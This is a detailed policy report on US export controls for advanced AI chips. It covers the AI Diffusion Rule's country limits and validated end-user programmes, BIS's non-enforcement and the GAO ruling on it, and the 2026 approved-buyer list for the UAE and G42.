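There is no known case of a data centre entering the programme. Any approved operator should appear on the official list, because suppliers could use the authorisation only for companies named there. When BIS reissued the list with the October 2024 rule, it added a column for the type of approval, and every entry was "General", the new name for the older programme. Under the January 2025 revision, BIS was to add operators with national approval to the same list. BIS's amendment of September 2025 concerned the three Korean-owned chip plants in China. eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* shows that the list and a set of guidelines for data centres were still part of the regulations in July 2026.

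An admission to the programme between these dates is unlikely to have escaped notice, because BIS would have had to publish it and the operator would have had strong reasons to advertise it to customers and investors.

Lack of time is the simplest explanation for the first months. BIS rewrote the programme on 13 January 2025, 103 days after it began. In 2007 the committee took about four months to approve the first firms, even though it already knew them and needed no assurances from a foreign government. Applicants in 2024 also had good reason to hold back, because BIS had announced at the outset that it was still drafting further regulations and guidance for the programme, and the November presidential election made it uncertain who would apply them.

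The rewriting does not explain the next twenty-two months, when the revised authorisation remained in the regulations. Demand is unlikely to have disappeared, since most countries in the Middle East still needed licences after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, as Mondaq points out. But the revised authorisation was part of that rule, so an operator that applied after May would have been preparing security plans and lobbying its government for a status that BIS had already said it intended to rescind. BIS rescinded it in November 2026.

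## The AI Diffusion Rule's approved buyers and national limits

BIS rewrote the data-centre programme in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule set a worldwide licence requirement but eased that requirement according to the buyer's home country, the size of the order and the security measures the buyer accepted. It took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply.

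### Three groups of countries

BIS put 18 foreign destinations in a group of close allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in this group could buy any number of chips for use there without a licence.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these sales as free of restrictions, which was nearly true. The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models. If the buyer was to receive 253 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s), the supplier had to send the certificate to BIS. The exemption also depended on where the buyer and its ultimate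 parent were headquartered, so a Polish cloud company could not avoid the limits by opening a German subsidiary.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. All remaining countries except the close allies fell into a middle group, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts at about 120 countries. It included Saudi Arabia, the UAE, India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the close allies. The rest, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle group.

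These countries had previously faced very different export controls. Since 2023, a Saudi buyer had needed a licence for even a single H100, while a Polish buyer could order thousands without one. The Diffusion Rule treated the two alike, which gave Saudi Arabia an exemption for small orders and Poland a national limit.

### The national limit and the small-order exemption

Each middle-group country had a limit of 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips rated at about 15,800 TPP each. BIS would presume in favour of licence applications until a country reached its limit, and would refuse them after that. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and a country regained room under its limit when chips broke down or left the country.

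The national limit was the same for Luxembourg as for India. A government that gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips could have its limit raised to as much as double, about 100,000 H100s. The White House said these agreements would also align the country's clean-energy efforts with American ones. BIS listed no countries as having given assurances when it published the rule.

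Because the limit was set in TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips if they were faster. A country could have bought only 25,000 chips with twice the H100's rating, which would have given it the same total computing power as 50,000 H100s. It therefore could not have kept pace with the United States by buying better chips each year.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national limit, as long as the buyer received no more than 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year. The buyer had to certify that it was still within this allowance, and the supplier had to tell BIS before making any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. That may well be right for the number of orders, but one large data centre can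 take as many chips as dozens of small buyers.

The allowance covered a whole corporate group, so a company could not get more chips by ordering through subsidiaries. But BIS relied on the buyer's own certificate for this. A smuggler who set up ten apparently unrelated firms could have asked for 17,000 chips a year without any official reviewing the sales.

The Saudi company's order for 1,000 H100s in the earlier example was small enough for the exemption as BIS described it, but the regulation itself was less clear. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a public archive of AI laws, includes a separate provision listing the only licence exceptions that exporters could use for most D:1 and D:4 countries. The new exemption is missing from that list, probably by oversight.

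The rule also controlled the *weights* of the most advanced models, the numbers that a model learns in training and determine its behaviour. It generally counted a model as advanced if its developer had not published the weights and had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. If chips run at 40 per cent of their full speed during training, a reasonable assumption, 1,700 H100s (the lower limit) would need almost five years to perform that many operations. A single cluster of 50,000 (the higher limit) would need about two months.

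The small-order exemption was therefore safe in this respect. BIS said the national limit would let countries develop any model "short of the frontier", but a country that put its entire allowance in one data centre could have crossed the rule's own threshold for an advanced model. BIS was presumably counting on buyers to spread the chips over many sites and on the leading developers to be using far more computing power soon.

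### Universal and National validated end users

The rule split the data-centre authorisation of October 2024 into two. *Universal VEU* status was open to companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. One approval covered data centres anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. BIS said it would decide complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate". An approved company had to give 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data centre and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS could still impose a licence requirement or extra conditions on such moves.

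A Universal VEU had no fixed limit on its number of chips. Instead, BIS restricted where the company could put them, adding up the TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- At least 75 per cent had to be in the United States or the 18 allies.
- No more than 7 per cent could be in any one country outside that group.
- A company with headquarters in the United States had to keep at least 50 per cent at home.

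A company that used its full 7 per cent in each of three middle-group countries would have had only 4 per cent left for all the others.

*National VEU* status was open to companies from anywhere except D:5 and Macau, but each approval was for one country. The company could hold chips there up to a ceiling that rose over time:

| Period | Ceiling per company and country (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
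|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS seems to have started from round numbers of H100s, since every ceiling is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP. It set the ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The ceilings were cumulative, so a company with 40,000 chips in March 2025 could add 20,000 in April, not another 60,000.

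Approved companies' chips did not count towards the national limit, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains with an example. A company without approval used up some of its host country's allowance each time BIS granted it a licence, but once it became a National VEU, it had its own allowance. Several National VEUs could operate in the same country, each with the full ceiling, so a country with enough trustworthy operators had no overall limit. The 50,000 limit that dominated public discussion of the rule applied only to chips for companies that could not or would not qualify.

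National VEUs faced closer supervision than Universal VEUs. Only National VEUs had to give BIS a list of their current customers twice a year. BIS could also add requirements for them based on the country's risks, but it committed not to add any to a Universal VEU's original approval. Under either status, if one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

### A site with 60,000 H100s

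Suppose a Polish cloud company wanted to install 60,000 H100s, or 949.5 million TPP, in a data centre near Warsaw.

Without approved status, the company could not have done so by the end of 2027 unless the Polish government obtained a higher limit. Even if BIS had licensed Poland's entire allowance to it, the company would have had only 50,000 chips. It could have added 1,700 a year under the small-order exemption, for a three-year total of 55,100. Other Polish buyers would then have been restricted to orders within that exemption. If Poland had given the assurances needed to double its limit, the site would have fitted within it, leaving 40,000 chips for everyone else. The company would still have needed to obtain a series of licences, generally valid for one year and each supported by a firm purchase order, before competitors used up the allowance.

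As a National VEU, the company could have had all 60,000 chips in place from April 2025, reaching the ceiling for that quarter. It could have added 40,000 more by the end of the year, and none of the chips would have counted toward Poland's national limit. But one provision made National VEU status conditional on an arrangement between the US and host governments, and BIS could revoke the status if either government withdrew. The main text of the regulation said only that the United States "may" seek assurances before approval, so the rule left the same uncertainty about the host government's role as the October 2024 version.

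Suppose an American cloud company with Universal VEU status built the same data centre. It would have had to own about 857,000 H100 equivalents worldwide to keep the 60,000 chips within 7 per cent of its total. At least 643,000 would have had to be in the United States and the 18 allies, including at least 429,000 in the United States. Probably only a few of the largest technology companies could have met that condition in 2025. A company that did could have built near Warsaw after giving notice. It would not have needed an agreement with the Polish government, and its chips would not have counted towards Poland's limit.

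A smaller company from an allied country might have preferred National VEU status. For example, a German firm with 100,000 H100 equivalents could have put only 7,000 of them in Poland as a Universal VEU, but up to 60,000 as a National VEU in the second quarter of 2025.

The Polish company could also have rented computing power from the American one. BIS let approved operators rent out chips for *inference*, the running of a finished model, and sell access to models over a network. They needed permission to train the most advanced models in a middle-group country or to rent chips to a middle-group company for training such models. Polish firms could therefore have had access to plenty of computing power in Poland, but American companies would probably have owned much of it.

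### Security requirements for approved buyers

The conditions for both kinds of approval were in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. The text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* runs to 19 paragraphs. Some concern the location of chips and the training of models, as described above. The rest amount to a security standard for the whole company:

- The company had to be free of ties to military and intelligence bodies covered by US export controls, including joint research. It had to follow American rules on investment in China even if it was not American, and report joint ventures with companies from D:5 countries or Macau.
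- It had to show that no owner or lender from those places could control or influence it. It also had to report their stakes and loans, apart from very small holdings in some listed companies.
- It could not depend on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in those places, or on equipment that the US telecoms regulator had listed as a security risk.
- Its data centres had to meet the controls that the US government requires of cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, known as FedRAMP High. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year.
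- The rooms holding the servers could have no windows. Each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, along with protection against tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
- The operator had to keep logs of use and store the weights of advanced models on dedicated devices. It had to limit the rate at which data could leave through any connection to the weights, with stricter controls wherever a thief could extract them within six months.
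- It had to vet everyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau. Former employees of companies from those places needed extra vetting.
- It had to track chips in transit, report thefts within 30 days and dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify.
- It could not support human rights abuses or repression, including censorship and unlawful surveillance.

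The company also had to account for the chips at each of its sites twice a year, on different dates from its ordinary VEU reports, and keep its records for five years. Penalties for a breach included losing approval in one country or worldwide and being refused future licences.

Drawing on its experience with the October 2024 programme, BIS replaced the exclusion of all Chinese-origin equipment with conditions that named the kinds of equipment that could give an adversary access or leverage. But the new conditions were also harder for a new company to meet. American cloud companies that served the US government already knew the FedRAMP process and had assessors available, while a Polish or Saudi operator might have had to start from scratch.

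National VEU applicants also had to explain how they could check that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within that time can be no more than about 100 kilometres from the server. A buyer could therefore prove a chip's location without an inspector's visit, provided nobody had tampered with the chip or the server.

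BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet three of the most demanding parts of the standard, on data-centre security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. Before then, an approved buyer could in principle have received tens of thousands of chips based on a promise to comply.

### The case for the rule

BIS argued that developers could train the most advanced models only with large clusters of chips, which are easier to regulate than software. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them around the world at once, and BIS saw some risk of such theft even in an allied country with good export controls. It therefore wanted the largest clusters located where it thought theft and misuse were least likely. In a BIS press release, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely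 allied countries.

The rule also responded to diversion. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. Under a worldwide requirement, officials could see where large numbers of chips were going and attach conditions to sales they had no reason to refuse. Holding the middle group about a year behind the leaders would also give governments and developers time to study the dangers of each generation of models before more countries could produce them.

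The most persuasive argument for the rule was that it encouraged companies to improve security. An unapproved company had to share a limit of 50,000 H100s with everyone else in its country, while an approved one could have 320,000 of its own by 2027. BIS said it wanted the national limits to push companies towards approval. Few governments had set security standards for AI data centres, and the offer of more chips gave companies a reason to accept one without the United States having to legislate abroad. The offer also gave governments a reason to negotiate.

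The planned one-year lag was more doubtful. It depended on BIS's January 2025 forecast of cluster sizes two years later, and on computing power remaining a good guide to a model's abilities. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge. If developers learned to train equally good models with fewer chips, the ceilings would have allowed more than BIS intended, and if the leaders' clusters grew faster than expected, the middle group would have fallen further behind.

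### Objections from companies and governments

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the rule as perhaps the most ambitious use of "technological statecraft" in modern history. Much of the opposition was to that ambition, because BIS had imposed worldwide quotas without first publishing a proposal for comment, days before a new administration took over. The Federal Register (2025) entry lists 67 comments by mid-May.

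On the day BIS released the rule, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and would control technology already common in gaming computers. His objection about gaming was weak, because BIS had also widened an existing exception so that gaming cards could be exported without a licence to any country outside D:5 and Macau. His complaint about competitiveness was more serious. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, an American cloud company, argued that the rule would give Chinese competitors much of the world market.

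Defenders of the rule replied that Chinese companies could not yet make enough advanced chips to meet China's own demand, so a buyer that reached its limit on Nvidia chips had no comparable supplier. That was a good answer for 2025, but it was less convincing for a country planning data centres for the following ten years, which might start working with Huawei early because it could not count on future American supply.

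Microsoft objected even though it was among the companies most likely to qualify for Universal VEU status. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to keep the security standards but drop the numerical limits on the middle group. He thought the limits would make customers in countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India doubt whether American companies could supply them as their needs grew.

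Whether Smith's proposal would have been enough depends on the risk. Guards, outside assessors and customer checks directly address theft and diversion, and size alone does not make a data centre unsafe if it meets a strict standard. But only a limit on the quantity of chips addresses the risk that the most powerful AI systems might come to depend on data centres in the Gulf, whose governments could then use that dependence to bargain with Washington. BIS was worried about both risks, and the rule would have been easier to defend if BIS had said which limits served which purpose.

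On the day the rule was announced, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern that it restricted some EU countries but not others. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In the EU's single market, a company can normally move its equipment from Berlin to Warsaw as freely as from Berlin to Munich, but the Diffusion Rule could have required an American licence for the move to Warsaw.

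BIS said it chose the 18 allies because they had measures against diversion and an industry likely to use AI in the common interest. It did not explain in the preamble why Ireland met these criteria and Poland, a NATO ally on Russia's border, did not. All EU members apply the same regulation on exports of sensitive goods but enforce it separately, so any case for treating them differently had to rest on enforcement or on the size of their technology industries.

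The rule's supporters could point out that Poland could negotiate a doubled limit and that its companies could apply for National VEU status. Those routes would have met most practical needs, but having to negotiate for chips that Germany could buy freely would still have caused political offence. Even with these exceptions, the rule was a new restriction on Poland.

Anthropic, an American AI developer, supported the rule but asked BIS in April 2025 to lower the threshold for small orders so that smugglers could not exploit it. It also favoured letting middle-group countries buy more chips if they reached agreements with the United States and had secure data centres. These changes would have shifted the burden from large, visible operators to small buyers, whom BIS had decided to trust so that licensing would stay manageable.

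### Non-enforcement and the GAO decision

On 13 May 2025, before any of the limits applied, BIS, under the Trump administration, announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS also promised to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement.

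The announcement meant exporters could stop preparing for the May deadline, but it had not changed the regulations. A supplier that shipped 5,000 H100s to Poland without a licence would have been relying on a press release that contradicted the regulations still in print.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether BIS should have submitted its decision to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new rule can take effect only after the agency sends it to both houses and the head of GAO, and Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it by a special procedure. The Commerce Department told GAO in January 2026 that the press release was not a rule under the act. The department argued that the release only announced the start of a process to rescind the Diffusion Rule and described how BIS would use its enforcement discretion.

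GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, accepted half of this argument, finding that Commerce did not have to submit the planned rescission because it was not yet final. The department's own documents had been unclear on this point. According to GAO, one version of the press release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission and another that it had "initiated" one.

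GAO reached the opposite conclusion about BIS's instruction to staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, finding that the instruction was itself a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress. GAO reasoned that BIS had not put the instruction out for comment or presented it as a draft, and that it suspended the duties of everyone covered by the AI Diffusion Rule to obtain licences and file reports.

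The decision had little practical force. GAO cannot compel an agency to act on its opinions, and a resolution disapproving the non-enforcement policy would have needed President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. The decision was useful to exporters mainly because it confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after BIS had stopped enforcing it.

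## The United Arab Emirates, from individual licences to a list of approved buyers

When BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, buyers in the United Arab Emirates still needed a licence for every order of advanced chips, as they had since 2023. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, President Trump announced an AI partnership with the Emirati government. BIS took another fourteen months to turn the partnership into a regulation. In the meantime, the United States licensed American cloud companies to install chips in the UAE, and then licensed an Emirati company, G42, on terms that remain largely secret.

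### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group with interests in cloud computing, spacecraft and genomics. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a member of the royal family and the UAE's national security adviser, so American officials could hardly treat it as an ordinary private buyer. A May 2025 Reuters report published by KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, attributes the limits on the UAE's access to American chips under President Biden to the country's ties to China.

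G42 began cutting its ties to China before it had any assurance of getting chips. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg report, the company promised to divest from Huawei. It also told American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. The Huawei promise cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

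These were promises to lawmakers and a business partner, none of whom could grant an export licence. They still had some force, because Microsoft had its standing in Washington to protect and could monitor G42 from its board seat. But Microsoft also owns a stake in G42, which is worth more if G42 gets more chips. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) counts Microsoft's influence in Washington among the UAE's advantages in any dispute over chip access.

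### The framework of May 2025

The two governments' agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, provides for a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first site, of 1 gigawatt, would meet "robust US security standards", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42 was to lead a consortium of American partners. The first project, Stargate UAE, is a cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the Emirati ambassador in Washington expected 200 megawatts of capacity in 2026.

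In return, the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. It also agreed, in the White House's words quoted by KSL, to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This is a loose test, because an Emirati fund could perhaps meet it by lending to an American project that would have gone ahead anyway. Neither government has published a method of counting or a deadline.

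Reuters' sources said the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The American statements at the time did not confirm the figure.

### Licences for American companies, then for G42 and Humain

The framework did not change the EAR, so every chip for the campus still needed a licence. BIS first approved American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in projects in the UAE. Smith said in early November 2025 that Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions". Emirati companies still had no approval.

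On 19 November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company that had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Each could receive chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so each approval covered the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule's ordinary limit for the whole of the UAE up to 2027 would have been 50,000 H100s.

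The approval was only a start for G42. If each processor, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 2 kilowatts, 35,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, a third of the capacity planned for 2026. Filling the first gigawatt would take about fourteen approvals of that size, so G42 has an obvious interest in a standing permission.

### Known and unpublished conditions

The Commerce Department said the approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS was discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance continuously, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. NDTV Profit reports that the agreements with the two governments include terms against diversion, but Bloomberg's sources would not describe the approvals' security conditions.

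G42 calls its safeguards the Regulated Technology Environment. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) describes it as a compliance framework developed by G42 and approved under Commerce Department guidelines. UAE Perspectives' *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), from a promotional Emirati site, mentions extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols. The most useful independent evidence comes from the US State Department, which acknowledged after a meeting with Emirati officials in March 2026 that the system was already operational. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the department also tied continued access to American chips to "demonstrable security compliance".

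The "common operating picture" may have been less advanced than the first announcements implied. The phrase normally means a shared, current view of information, which here could include where the chips are and who is using them. The November 2025 coverage said the licensing built on a common operating picture that the two countries had developed. Four months later, the State Department described a common operating picture as an additional mechanism that G42 and its American partners were still exploring.

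The rules of the Regulated Technology Environment are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how G42 screens its customers, whether anyone independent audits it, how often it reports to BIS, or whether American inspectors may enter its data centres unannounced. Export licences are normally confidential, and publishing a site's defences would help an attacker. But the Diffusion Rule contained a detailed security standard that any applicant could read, so some of these rules could have been published too.

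### The list of July 2026

BIS issued *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* on 10 July 2026 as a final rule, effective immediately and without public comment. It moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles) and into A:5, the group of close partners. This move alone would have ended the licence requirement for most chip sales, so BIS wrote a separate licence requirement for the UAE and exempted the buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR.

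Some of those buyers can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for close partners. It covers certain military goods, commercial satellites, industrial equipment and data centre equipment such as thermal security cameras.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Eligible | None |
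| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No licence | Not eligible | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Eligible | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence, with favourable review | Not eligible | Not applicable |
| Other companies | Licence | Not eligible | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the *ultimate consignee* (the party that finally receives the goods) and all the end users are on the list. Mondaq notes that intermediaries need not be listed. For example, a distributor might buy GB300 servers from an American manufacturer for Stargate UAE, with a freight company in Dubai handling them. If G42 takes delivery, and G42 and OpenAI are the only end users, nobody needs a licence. If the state oil company wants one rack for its own offices, the supplier needs a licence for that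 rack, because the approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors.

G42's approval is also narrower than the American companies'. BIS approved the eight "as well as their subsidiaries", but for G42 it named only the parent, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. On a strict reading, G42's space and genomics businesses would need licences to receive chips themselves.

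BIS did not explain whether a company that rents computing power from G42 counts as an end user. Such a company probably did not count under the July rule, because the EAR's definition refers to a person who receives the goods, and a cloud customer receives none. If it did count, G42 could have rented only to other approved buyers, which would make little sense for a data centre meant to serve the region.

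The amended regulation also had a gap. According to Mondaq, it exempted approved buyers only for the weaker chips in paragraph b of the control entries. The most powerful chips, in paragraph a, were still subject to the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, and BIS said only in the preamble that it would not enforce this against approved buyers. A supplier sending G42 the chips it most wanted therefore had to rely on that statement. The November 2026 rule seems to have closed the gap. Holland & Knight describe a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only pre-approved entities.

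BIS expected the July rule to cut licence applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods, saving 25 hours of form-filling. Approved buyers gain far more from being able to order when they are ready to build.

### How BIS adds a buyer

Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days from receiving the request to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. An approval may cover chips, STA goods or both. BIS must tell the company the decision within another five days and, if the request is approved, begin adding the company to the list. The regulation sets no deadline for completing the addition.

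BIS committed to judging each case on American national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's "compliance capabilities and track record", but did not specify what evidence an applicant must submit. In *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the security arrangements that some Emirati companies made under earlier authorisations to shape what the US government asks of others. That is plausible, but a new applicant would have to model its application on arrangements whose rules it cannot read.

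The procedure also involves fewer decision-makers than the validated end-user programme, which requires a unanimous vote of four departments. The Secretary of Commerce decides alone, and the regulation gives neither of the other two officials a veto. The Defense Department has no formal role, even though the main fear about diversion concerns China's armed forces. Having a single decision-maker should make the process faster, but it also gives officials with doubts less power to insist on better safeguards.

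### The expiry date and the "U.S. companies" clause

G42 and Core42 received approvals lasting 270 days. Under the regulation, these "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS adds in the preamble that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply through the ordinary advisory-opinion procedure to stay on the list.

BIS did not define the phrase, and the American export-control specialists whom EnterpriseAM consulted had never seen such a requirement before. BIS usually goes by a company's headquarters, and it called the other eight companies on the list "U.S.-headquartered". Its use of a different term for G42 leaves several possibilities:

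- G42 could incorporate in an American state. This would be cheap, but it would leave the same people in control of the chips.
- It could sell a majority stake to an American company. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.
- It could put its most sensitive operations in a separate unit under American control, with its own board.

Even a complete change of ownership might not keep the approval from expiring. The regulation makes no exception if G42 becomes American, so BIS would still have to publish a notice to prevent that.

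BIS gave no reason for the deadline. EnterpriseAM suggests that the deadline lets Washington review the arrangement if problems arise, gives Washington something to trade for Emirati investment, or reflects the administration's interest in owning stakes in strategic companies such as Intel. A security review would explain the deadline, but not the demand that G42 change its nationality. The motive may also be legal, since American courts and investigators can reach a US company's managers and records far more easily than an Emirati one's.

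Some of G42's customers want to avoid that reach. The company sells "sovereign AI", meaning that governments in the Middle East and Africa can use its data centres while keeping legal and political control of their work. American law enforcement with a warrant can demand data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership "would fatally compromise the core pitch" of this business.

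G42 has said only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and continually assesses its options. It can apply for renewal and should have an answer within 30 days, so it does not have to choose between a sale and a cut-off. As of December 2026, no extension is known. If the approval lapses, G42 will keep the chips it has, but suppliers will need licences for new orders. The Korean chipmakers faced similar pressure over their factories in China, and G42's spending on the Abu Dhabi campus will grow each month until the deadline.

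### Safeguards in the list and outside it

The approved-entity list does the same basic job as the Data Center VEU did, but BIS attached far fewer published conditions to it.

| Subject | Data Center VEU, national version | Approved-entity list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Ceiling for each company and country | No limit |
| Location | Approved sites only | Any of the company's addresses in the UAE |
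| Stock of chips and customers | Reports to BIS twice a year | No regular reports |
| Site security | Detailed standard with yearly outside assessment | No standard |
| Chinese equipment and influence | Restrictions on suppliers, owners and lenders | No restriction |
| Inspection | Consent to on-site reviews | No such consent |
| Duration | Until BIS revokes it | Until BIS changes the list, except for G42 and Core42 |

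BIS entered "reserved" in the list's address column for G42 and Core42. Officials may know from the licence negotiations where the chips are, but a supplier cannot use the list to check an unfamiliar delivery address.

The list does restrict who can receive the chips. An unlisted Emirati company needs a licence, whether it gets them from abroad or from an approved buyer. BIS also warned that approval does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR. Morgan Lewis adds that the general bans on evading the rules, helping others to break them, and dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation still apply.

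These rules mostly depend on somebody noticing a problem. The validated end-user reports would have covered every approved data centre, including those nobody suspected. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but one office cannot replace regular reports on hundreds of thousands of chips.

The gap matters differently for each kind of buyer. Lighter conditions are easier to defend for Microsoft and Oracle, because BIS can investigate and fine them in the United States, where both have large businesses to lose. BIS relies on the alliance for the Emirati armed forces, and on the Regulated Technology Environment and the unpublished terms of November 2025 for G42. It is unclear how many of those terms still bind G42, because the EAR generally release a buyer from the conditions of a licence once the same goods no longer need one. If G42 was released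 in July, its reporting duties may now rest on a private agreement or on the framework between the two governments.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS gave mainly military and commercial reasons for the change. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) credits it with supporting Operation Epic Fury, the war against Iran. BIS also said that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). These are good reasons to reward an ally, but they are weak evidence on whether G42 can keep chips out of Chinese hands. On that question, BIS cited the UAE's strategic trade controls, which it called a regional leader,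 and the country's cooperation with American officials.

Critics doubted that this was enough. Before the November 2025 approvals, some security officials in the Trump administration had worried that the Gulf states' continuing ties to Beijing could let China's military benefit from the chips or from AI systems running on them. After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to reported concerns about diversion to China. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied that some commentary on the rule was inaccurate and that the change would strengthen AI security. G42's break with Huawei partly supports him, since the company gave up existing suppliers to get American chips and could lose those chips if it went back. But his case is weakened by the lack of a published audit that outsiders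 could check.

Warren also alleged favouritism and called the rule corrupt. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty, and that the president had made $263 million in connection with the deal. She asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, to testify.

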